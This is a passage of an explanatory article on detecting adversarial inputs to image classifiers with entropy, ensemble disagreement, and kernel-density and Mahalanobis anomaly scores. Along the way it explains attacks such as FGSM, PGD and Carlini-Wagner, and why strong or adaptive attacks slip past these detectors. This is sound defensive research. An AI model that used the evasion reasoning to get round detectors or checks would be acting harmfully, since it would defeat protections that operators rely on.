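# Detecting adversarial inputs with predictive entropy, ensemble disagreement and anomaly scores

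## Adversarial inputs and how a detector is judged

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often so slightly that a person sees no difference, to make a machine learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. A detector defends the model by computing a score for each input and rejecting inputs with suspicious scores. Three scores are common: the entropy of the model's prediction, the disagreement among several models given the same input, and the input's distance from normal data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the field's vocabulary comes from there.

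A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as truck and airplane. For each image, a neural network produces ten raw numbers, the logits z₁ to z₁₀. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all ten exponentials. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and researchers usually read that probability as the model's confidence. But nothing in the formula links confidence to whether the prediction is correct. The ten probabilities are positive and add up to one for any input, so the network also divides probability among the ten classes when given a picture of a teapot or television static, which belongs to none of them.

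### Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

The standard example of an adversarial input, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), is a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern added to its pixels. It still looks like a panda, but the network classifies it as a gibbon. More generally, the attacker takes an input x and finds a small change δ such that the model's prediction for x + δ differs from its prediction for x. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that the field has no precise definition of the term, but that it commonly means an input that is close to a real data point and wrongly classified with a high score. In a wider sense, the term covers any input that someone deliberately alters to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output, including visible changes such as a sticker on a road sign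 or a reworded request to a chatbot.

An out-of-distribution input differs from the model's training data, whether or not anyone intended the difference. Researchers usually simulate such inputs with a second dataset. For example, *GIT* (2023), a study of detectors, feeds images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial inputs differ from out-of-distribution inputs in intent and in their dependence on the model. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) stresses the second difference. An attacker designs an adversarial input to make a particular model fail, whereas an image of a house number is foreign to CIFAR-10 whichever network processes it. The two kinds of input also differ in their distance from normal data. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues,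 2024) sorts abnormal inputs by change of meaning and change of appearance. In this scheme, out-of-distribution inputs show something from a class the model never learned. Adversarial inputs keep their meaning and barely change in appearance, so they are closer to normal data than inputs with a changed style or setting.

Out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs can overlap. An attacker can perturb an image of an unknown class until an out-of-distribution detector accepts it as normal, which makes the image both out-of-distribution and adversarial. Good performance on ordinary out-of-distribution images, such as house numbers, therefore does not show that a detector can find adversarially perturbed images, such as an altered picture of a panda.

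### How large a change, and how attackers find it

Most attacks on images work within a budget, which limits how much the attacker may change the image. The change can be measured in several ways. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives an L∞ budget of 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR images. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value of every pixel by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the full range. A CIFAR image has 3,072 such values, so changing all of them by the maximum gives an L2 change of about 1.7.

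Single-step attacks use the whole budget at once. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the model's error fastest, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. A variant, FGM, uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM and reported a network that misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs with an average confidence of 97.6%.

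Iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. They are usually stronger than single-step attacks because the gradient changes as the image changes. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the budget and moves the image back to the budget's edge whenever a step goes outside it. The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds part of the previous steps' direction to each new step.

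Other attacks look for the smallest change that works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, notes that FGSM's designers aimed for speed rather than minimal changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the squared L2 size of the change plus a penalty that falls as the logit of the attacker's chosen class rises above all the others. The parameter κ sets how far above them it must rise. At κ = 0 the model only just assigns the altered image to the chosen class, while at higher values it does so with great confidence. DeepFool treats the model as if it were linear near the input, computes the shortest step to the boundary of another class, takes it, and repeats until the prediction changes. The choice of attack matters for any detector that uses the model's confidence, because an image that has barely crossed a boundary gets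 nearly equal probabilities for two classes, while one that PGD has pushed as far as the budget allows may get almost all its probability on one.

A patch attack changes one region of an image without limit and leaves the rest untouched. It suits the physical world, where an attacker can't adjust every pixel a camera records. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes two similar attacks in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. One uses black and white stickers to defeat a road-sign classifier, and the other uses printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or impersonate someone else.

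Attackers who cannot see inside a model can train a substitute for the same task, use the substitute's gradients to craft adversarial inputs, and send those inputs to the target model. These transfer attacks often work even when the two models differ in design and training data.

Other adversarial inputs are meaningless images that a model classifies with confidence, and these have no original to be close to. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that people could not recognise but that leading networks of the time labelled with 99.99% confidence. Standard networks still had this weakness in 2026, when Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient of a chosen class until its probability passed 90%. For those networks, the resulting images still looked like noise.

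Most of these methods are about a decade old, but researchers still usually test detectors on them. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for instance, evaluates its detector on FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, the newer Square Attack, and AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks that researchers run together.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their knowledge of the detector. NIST classifies attackers by their knowledge of the model. White-box attackers know everything about it, black-box attackers can at most send it inputs and read the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Black-box attacks can still be practical, since recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

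Attackers differ in their knowledge of the detector and their access to it. The weakest attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the model. A stronger attacker can query the detector by sending inputs and observing which ones it rejects. This attacker can then search for accepted inputs by trial and error or train an imitation of the detector to practise on. The strongest attacker knows the detector completely and looks for an input that defeats the model and the detector at once. An attack designed with knowledge of both is called an adaptive attack.

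Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define similar levels of zero, limited and perfect knowledge. Their limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and how it was trained, but cannot see the trained detector. Later papers use these labels differently. In *A Few Large Shifts*, a "limited knowledge" attacker has full access to the classifier but is unaware of the detector, which Carlini and Wagner call zero knowledge.

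A detector should at least work against an attacker who doesn't know about it, because one that fails this test will also fail against attackers who do. NIST and *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on moving detectors between networks, both call for tests against strong adaptive attacks. These tests are needed because Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to defeat all ten detectors they examined.

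### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A typical detector reduces its evidence about an input to a single score. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), for example, a higher score means that the input is more likely to be adversarial. The operator picks a threshold and rejects inputs that score above it. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one alone is not very informative.

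The AUC, short for area under the curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores above a random normal one. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and three adversarial inputs score 3, 5 and 6. The adversarial input scores higher in eight of the nine possible normal-adversarial pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

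Reversing the sign of all six scores lowers the AUC to 1/9, or 0.11, but the scores still contain the same information. An AUC near 0 therefore means that the detector separates attacked inputs from ordinary ones well but gives the attacked ones lower scores. An operator who knew this could flag low scores instead. This happens in practice because many attacks drive up the probability of one class. As Smith and Gal explain, that also lowers the entropy of the prediction, so an attacked image can look less uncertain than an ordinary one. Reversing the rule only helps if the operator knows the direction in advance and all attacks share it. If some attacks raise the score and others lower it, the AUC over the mixture can be 0.5 even though a rule with two thresholds would catch many of them.

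Two conventions in the literature can mislead readers. Karunanayake and colleagues treat normal inputs as the positives, so their "FPR95" is the share of abnormal inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones, not the rate of false alarms. Common test setups also count only altered images that cause a misclassification, as *GIT* notes, so the measured detection rate excludes attacks that failed to change the prediction.

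Neither the AUC nor the two rates depend on how common attacks are. The usefulness of an alarm depends on it heavily. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, and that a detector catches 90% of these at a false positive rate of 5%. Out of a million inputs:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| All | 50,085 | 949,915 | 1,000,000 |

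Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms are correct, or about 0.18%. On a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and normal inputs, almost 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the lower base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%, or one normal input in 11,000.

NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passed the inputs it was uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these inputs, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, roughly 2%. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using gradients.

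### The off-manifold hypothesis

Most detectors rely on a hypothesis about geometry. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels is noise, and natural images occupy a thin region of the whole space, called the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, out of 3,072 dimensions. In Smith and Gal's version of the hypothesis, adversarial inputs lie off this manifold, where no training data constrained the model and its output is extrapolation. If so, one could detect them by measuring their distance from natural data, or something that grows with that distance, such as a model's uncertainty.

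The idea that adversarial inputs lie away from the manifold of clean data is a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. *GeoDetect* (2026) supports it for models that process images and text together. In CLIP, a widely used model of this type, attacks shifted the internal representations of images towards directions that are rare among clean images. The paper's mathematical argument is weaker evidence than this measurement because it assumes that clean representations lie near the manifold and adversarial ones lie away from it.

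Salvatore and colleagues, however, cite work by Stutz, Hein and Schiele that also found adversarial inputs on the manifold, and conclude that the off-manifold hypothesis cannot be the full explanation. They attribute adversarial inputs to the model instead. The set of images that a standard network confidently classifies as a cat, for example, extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, so nearly any image is close to one in that set. On this account, many adversarial inputs will be off the manifold, but they don't have to be. They add that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial inputs exist. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had already disputed that such inputs differ intrinsically from natural images.

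Even where the hypothesis holds, an input far from natural data is not necessarily an attack. A harmless photograph of something the model never learned also lies outside the region of the training data, so a detector that measures distance will tend to flag it too.

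## Predictive entropy and ensemble disagreement

The simplest uncertainty score uses only the probabilities that a classifier already produces. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction divides its probability among the classes. If p(k) is the probability of class k, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log p(k)

where the sum runs over all classes and a class with probability zero adds nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and the entropies below are in nats unless the text says otherwise. For a classifier with ten classes:

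| Prediction | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.99 for one class, with the other nine sharing 0.01 evenly | 0.078 |
| 0.5 for each of two classes | 0.693 |
| 0.1 for each of the ten classes | 2.303 |

The last value, log 10, is the maximum entropy for ten classes. An entropy detector rejects inputs whose entropy exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that an attack spreads the model's predicted probability across several classes.

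### How an attack changes the entropy

Whether that assumption holds depends on where the attack stops. Suppose a network classifies images as cat or dog, and gives a dog photograph a dog logit 5 higher than its cat logit, for an entropy of 0.040. As the attacker changes the image, the gap shrinks and the entropy rises, reaching 0.693 when the logits are equal and each class has probability 0.5. If the attacker continues, the cat logit becomes the larger one and the entropy falls again. It is 0.365 when the cat logit is 2 higher, 0.040 when it is 5 higher and 0.0005 when it is 10 higher, so a strong enough attack leaves the image with less entropy than it started with.

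With more classes, the entropy on the boundary is still at least 0.693, because the two largest probabilities are equal there and neither can exceed 0.5. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 therefore leave the entropy near or above this level, while PGD and larger values of κ usually push it much lower.

The fall in entropy that Smith and Gal describe is likely but not certain. With two classes, lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other. With ten, an attack that only lowers the probability of the original class could in principle leave the rest spread over the other nine. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on training classifiers to reject attacks, shows predictions as points in a triangle whose corners stand for complete confidence in one of three classes. An entropy rule accepts predictions near any corner, so it still accepts a prediction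 that a standard attack has moved from the right corner to a wrong one.

Entropy also causes false alarms on ordinary data. An unaltered handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 should get a divided prediction, which has high entropy. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the data and more training examples would not remove it. More examples would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If adversarial inputs lie away from the training data, they should raise epistemic uncertainty. But a single set of class probabilities doesn't show which kind is present, because either can produce a prediction of 0.5 for each of two classes.

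### Several predictions for one input

The usual way to separate them is to compare the predictions of several models. Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data about equally well. Their predictions should agree on inputs that resemble the training data, which constrained them all, and may differ elsewhere. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution describes how plausible each setting is, given the data. Researchers can't compute it exactly for a large network, so they draw a handful of samples from an approximation.

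Dropout provides samples with little computation. It is a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero on each pass, and engineers normally switch it off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. Each pass then uses a different random part of the network and gives a slightly different prediction, and the average over T passes serves as the final one. The paper showed that a network with dropout before every layer of weights is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model. The method needs no retraining if the network already used dropout.

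*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles, which take the unweighted average of the probabilities predicted by separately trained networks. The networks share an architecture and train on the whole training set, but each starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different order. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a common practice with other kinds of ensemble, made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks benefit from more data.

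Dropout requires much less training and memory than an ensemble. It needs only one training run and one set of weights, but it multiplies the computation per input by T, although the passes can run in parallel. Smith and Gal used 20 passes and applied dropout only near the end of the network, so the earlier layers need to run only once per image. An ensemble of M networks requires M training runs, M times the memory and M passes per input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five networks by default, and ensembles of large networks rarely have more than ten. The gains in accuracy also shrink as the ensemble grows. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

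The extra computation needed to train an ensemble produces more varied samples. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks by how often their predicted labels differed on CIFAR-10. Networks trained from different random starts reached similar accuracy but made different mistakes. Samples drawn around a single trained network, by dropout or by three other methods, made predictions close to that network's own, even when their weights were far from its weights. The researchers also tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers. The divergence between predictions was 0.384 for independently trained networks, 0.153 for networks from within one training run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for three methods of sampling around one solution, which did not include dropout.

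Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw the same difference in entropy when they trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. As they added members, the entropy on letters rose much faster for ensembles than for dropout, which still classified some letters as digits with almost complete confidence. Later work supports the explanation that separate training runs find different solutions. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes ensemble members as reliably settling in different basins, which are regions of weight space with low error.

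### Splitting predictive entropy in two

With several predictions for one input, predictive entropy means the entropy of their average. It splits exactly into two parts. Let pₘ(k) be the probability that model m gives to class k, and let p̄(k) be the average over all M models. Imagine picking a model at random and then drawing a label at random from its prediction. The combination of model m and class k comes up with probability pₘ(k)/M. If the label did not depend on the choice of model, the probability would be p̄(k)/M instead. Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities:

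I = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log [pₘ(k) / p̄(k)]

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so

I = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log pₘ(k) − (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) log p̄(k)

The first term is minus the average of the models' own entropies, which is minus the expected entropy. In the second term, averaging pₘ(k) over the models gives p̄(k), so that term, with its minus sign, becomes −Σₖ p̄(k) log p̄(k). This is the predictive entropy. Moving the expected entropy to the other side gives the identity:

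predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

The first formula also shows why mutual information measures disagreement. For each model, the inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution (here, the model's prediction) is from another (the average prediction). This divergence is never negative, and mutual information is zero only when all the models make the same prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define the disagreement of an ensemble as the sum of these divergences, which is M times the mutual information.

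Three cases with two models and two classes show how the parts behave:

| Probability of "cat" from each model | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

Predictive entropy is the same in the last two cases, even though both models are uncertain in one and confidently disagree in the other.

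### Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most of the literature treats predictive entropy as total uncertainty, expected entropy as its aleatoric part and mutual information as its epistemic part. A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still presents this as the standard decomposition. The argument is that fixing one model removes the uncertainty about which model is right, so any entropy that remains must come from the data. Mutual information is the remainder of the predictive entropy. It is also how much one would expect to learn about the right model by seeing the true label, which is small if the training data have already determined which model is right.

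Smith and Gal illustrated the difference in 2018 by blending pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. The first used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Blending the compressed numbers of two digits produced plausible but ambiguous digits. The second averaged the images pixel by pixel, which produced double exposures unlike any real digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information peaked for the double exposures but stayed roughly constant for the plausible digits, which resembled the training data. A detector that uses mutual information would therefore raise fewer false alarms on ambiguous but normal images than one that uses entropy.

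The identity holds, but its interpretation is disputed. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. If the members of a very large ensemble are spread evenly over every probability of "cat" from 0 to 1, they form a distribution that statisticians often use to represent knowing nothing, so all the uncertainty should be epistemic. But the decomposition assigns 0.72 bits to the aleatoric part and only 0.28 bits to the epistemic part. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members are certain of "cat" and the other half are certain of "dog". That ensemble rules out every probability in between, so it arguably represents more knowledge than the first one.

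They also found that equally wide spreads can receive different scores. The mutual information is 0.039 bits when the members' predictions are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.068 bits when they are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.

Wimmer and colleagues also object to using expected entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. It is an average over models that may all be wrong, so the true ambiguity of the data could be higher or lower. The ambiguity of a test image does not depend on the size of the training set, but in their experiments with a ten-network ensemble on CIFAR-10, expected entropy fell by 93% as the training set grew from 1% of the available images to all of them. They also doubt, on theoretical grounds, that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum, and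 if both use the same scale, nothing is left for the aleatoric part.

Researchers have responded in several ways. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a condition under which expected entropy equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over a group of inputs. Ordinary training does not guarantee that condition. Sale and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, replace entropy with measures that treat each class separately. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, keep the formulas but treat aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the model that makes the prediction, and epistemic uncertainty as the additional loss from using that model instead of the true one. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges the drawbacks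 of mutual information but uses it because it works in practice.

If attacks make ensemble members disagree, a detector can use that disagreement even if it measures epistemic uncertainty imperfectly. The objection still matters because when every member gives the same flat prediction for an unfamiliar input, mutual information is zero and the input looks merely ambiguous. Ambiguity may also make the score less reliable on other inputs. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), citing work by Tomov and colleagues, reports that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty become almost useless when the data contain substantial aleatoric uncertainty.

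### Small ensembles and large networks

The number of models also limits how much disagreement mutual information can measure. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations of expected entropy and mutual information an ensemble can produce. Mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of models or of classes, whichever is smaller. Five models can therefore disagree by at most 1.61 nats, even if there are ten classes and the entropy can reach 2.30.

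A tighter limit applies when the models are confident. Suppose four of five models are completely certain of "cat" and the fifth gives "dog" a probability of 0.01. The expected entropy (the aleatoric part) is 0.011 and the mutual information (the epistemic part) is 0.003. The aleatoric part is more than three times as large, even though the only uncertainty comes from one model differing from the others. Christensen and colleagues proved that, with two classes, no other set of five predictions with the same predictive entropy can have a larger epistemic share, and their simulations supported the general case. The limit weakens as the ensemble grows, because it applies only where expected entropy is below log 2 divided by the number of models.

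This affects large networks in particular, since they tend to make more confident predictions. Christensen and colleagues trained networks with 4 to 41 million parameters. As the networks grew, both parts of the uncertainty shrank, and mutual information fell to about 20% of the total for the largest. Despite these smaller values, larger networks were better at detecting unfamiliar classes. Expected entropy often detected those classes better than mutual information did, which is unexpected under the standard interpretation.

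Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes another reason for the shrinkage. A large network may already behave like an average over many smaller ones, and two averages over many models differ less than two single models do. Random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, show this effect directly, since disagreement between forests falls as each forest gains trees. An operator therefore can't reuse a mutual information threshold from a small network on a large one, or from an ensemble of five members on one of twenty.

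### Variance and variation ratios

Many early detectors used a simpler measure of disagreement. For each class, they computed the variance of its probability across the dropout passes, and then averaged the variances over the classes. Smith and Gal showed that this softmax variance approximates mutual information. They started from the identity, written class by class:

I = Σₖ [ (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k) log pₘ(k) − p̄(k) log p̄(k) ]

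Near 1, log p is approximately p − 1, the first term of its Taylor series. Replacing both logarithms gives

I ≈ Σₖ [ (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k)² − (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k) − p̄(k)² + p̄(k) ]

The average of pₘ(k) over the models is p̄(k), so the second and fourth terms cancel. For each class, this leaves the average of pₘ(k)² minus p̄(k)², which is the variance of pₘ(k) across the models. Mutual information is therefore roughly the sum of the class variances, or the number of classes times the mean variance.

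The approximation is crude because most class probabilities are nowhere near 1. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy function around the average prediction instead. This gives half the sum of each class's variance divided by its mean probability. The two versions differ most for confident predictions, as these examples with two models and two classes show:

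| Probability of "cat" from each model | Mutual information | Sum of variances | Half the sum of variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.0242 | 0.0200 | 0.0238 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 0.999 and 0.981 | 0.0050 | 0.0002 | 0.0041 |

In the last row, the plain variance is about thirty times too small because a probability averaging 0.01 can't have a variance above about 0.01, however much the models disagree about that class. Dividing by the mean corrects for this. The plain variance can still rank inputs sensibly, which is all a threshold requires, but it compresses differences among confident predictions, which strong attacks often produce.

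Variation ratios, which Smith and Gal credit to Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, use only the predicted labels. Each model or dropout pass votes for its most probable class, and the variation ratio is the share of votes that did not go to the winning class. If 15 of 20 passes vote for "cat", the variation ratio is 5/20, or 0.25. The measure is easy to compute but ignores confidence. Two models that give "cat" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 have a variation ratio of 0.5 although they almost agree, while two that give 0.60 and 0.80 differ more but have a variation ratio of 0.

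### Single networks that predict a distribution

Running many models takes a lot of computation, so some researchers train one network to output what an ensemble would produce. Each member of an ensemble predicts a set of class probabilities. A prior network represents these predictions as a distribution, usually a Dirichlet, which has one positive parameter αₖ per class. The average prediction for class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters and is called the precision. A higher precision means the predictions are closer together.

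*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) computes each αₖ as the exponential of the corresponding logit. The average prediction is the ordinary softmax, and the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards, sets the precision. Predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information all have exact formulas, so they need no sampling. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give an average prediction of 0.5 and 0.5, and so a predictive entropy of 0.693. But the mutual information is 0.193 for the first distribution, which is flat, and only 0.005 for the second, which concentrates tightly around 0.5, like the matching predictions of an ensemble on an ambiguous input.

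The drawback of this flexibility is that the network must learn from its training examples when to spread the cloud, because a single output layer has no separate members whose predictions could differ. The results therefore depend on which unfamiliar examples were used in training. In the same paper, a prior network trained on CIFAR-10 separated house numbers from normal images with an AUC of 0.982, against 0.895 for an ensemble. A prior network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, scored only 0.578 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, while the ensemble scored 0.765.

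Evidential networks use the same distribution with a different interpretation. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and αₖ is that evidence plus one. *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification* (2025) describes the parameters as pseudocounts, as if the network had seen that many examples of each class. With no evidence, every αₖ is 1 and the distribution is flat. The usual epistemic score is vacuity, the number of classes divided by α₀. For ten classes, it equals 1 with no evidence and 0.1 with 90 units of evidence. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives the standard training recipe, which includes a penalty that pushes the evidence towards zero on examples the network misclassifies.

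That penalty also affects behaviour under attack. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) attacked an evidential network trained on CIFAR-100 with FGSM. Without a penalty on incorrect evidence, vacuity stayed low as the attack grew stronger, so the network appeared to have plenty of evidence for its wrong answers. By contrast, *AEGIS* (2026), a detection system for camera images, reports that the entropy of its evidential classifier rose above the clean level of 0.23 under FGSM, PGD and patch attacks. The two results concern different scores and differently trained networks, but they show that predicting a distribution over probabilities does not by itself make attacked inputs look uncertain.

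Malinin and Gales argue more generally that these networks are harder to fool. To fool a detector based on ordinary confidence, an attacker needs only the right differences between logits. To imitate a normal input to a prior network, the attacker must also match the overall size of the logits. Fewer images meet both conditions, but an attack is still possible.

### Where disagreement fails

Disagreement helps only if the sampled models differ on the inputs that matter. Smith and Gal looked for regions where dropout samples do not differ. They used an autoencoder to compress handwritten digits to two numbers, reconstructed an image from each point in this two-dimensional space, and computed the mutual information of a dropout network on each image. Close to the real digits, the results looked reasonable. Further out, uncertainty should have been high everywhere, but there were holes where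 the network was very confident about images that were essentially nonsense. It classified one of these meaningless shapes as a 2.

Smith and Gal attribute these holes to dropout exploring the neighbourhood of one solution, which agrees with what Fort and colleagues measured a year later. If the network extrapolates confidently into a region without data, its slightly altered copies probably do so too. An attacker who searches for confident wrong answers can exploit such a region. Smith and Gal found that pooling the samples from several separately trained dropout networks into one ensemble filled in some of the holes. They judged the improvement by eye from the map, and they warn that even such an ensemble is not guaranteed to cover the posterior.

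Training the members separately does not remove the problem either, because an attack can mislead them all in the same way. Transfer attacks work because different networks often make the same mistake on the same altered image, and ensemble members share their training data and usually their architecture. An attacker with access to all the members can also follow the gradient of their average prediction, which pushes every member towards the same wrong class.

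Because expected entropy can't be negative, the identity implies that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. Suppose an attack on a ten-class ensemble raises the average probability of one wrong class to 0.99. Predictive entropy is then at most 0.078, as in the first table, and so is mutual information. Making the ensemble's average prediction confident enough also removes the disagreement, so the attacker doesn't have to know that a disagreement detector exists.

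## Anomaly scores

An anomaly score measures how far an input lies from normal data, whether or not the model is unsure about it. An altered image that every member of an ensemble classifies confidently may still lie far from normal data.

Pixels are a poor basis for comparing an input with the training data, because an attack with a budget of 8/255 changes a CIFAR image far less than two unrelated photographs usually differ. Most anomaly scores therefore use the network's features, the numbers its hidden layers compute. An attack that changes the prediction must change the features of the last hidden layer, because the logits are computed only from those features.

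### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed measuring how densely training images surround an input. The detector takes an image x and the class the network predicts for it. It computes the last hidden layer's features, φ(x), and compares them with the features of all n training images of the predicted class:

K(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

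A training image close to x adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. With σ = 1, three training images at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 from x give a density of 0.39, while three at distances 2, 3 and 3 give 0.006. The detector rejects images whose density is too low for the class the network assigned them.

The bandwidth σ sets how far each training image's influence reaches. If it is too small, the density has gaps between training images, and normal inputs that fall in these gaps look abnormal. If it is too large, the density is smooth and high even in places without data. The usual choice is the value that makes the training data most probable.

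Feinman and colleagues tracked a few handwritten digits through the steps of a BIM attack. The density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the prediction changed. The attack moved the images towards the wrong class but not all the way into it. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a lower density than its original in 70% of cases for FGSM and 99% for a BIM attack that continued well past the change of label. These figures slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a deployed detector doesn't have the original and must compare each image with a fixed threshold.

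The score works best when the attacked image is still far from the class the network assigns it to. If the image is close to that class, its density looks normal. An uncertainty score may still detect it if it is also near the boundary between classes. Feinman and colleagues considered the hardest case to be an image in a "pocket", beside the wrong class's data and far from any boundary.

### Mahalanobis distance

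Kernel density compares an input with every training image of a class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise each class by its average features instead. For an image with features f(x), the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

Dc(x) = (f(x) − μc)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μc)

Here μc is the average feature vector of the training images in class c. The covariance matrix Σ, which all classes share, describes how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. An input's anomaly score is its distance to the nearest class.

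Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where normal data vary little. Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with class A centred at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 4). Both features have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the centre of A in ordinary distance:

| Features | Ordinary distance to A | D to A | D to B | Anomaly score | Probability of A |
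|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 0.988 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 10.0 | 27.8 | 10.0 | 0.9999 |

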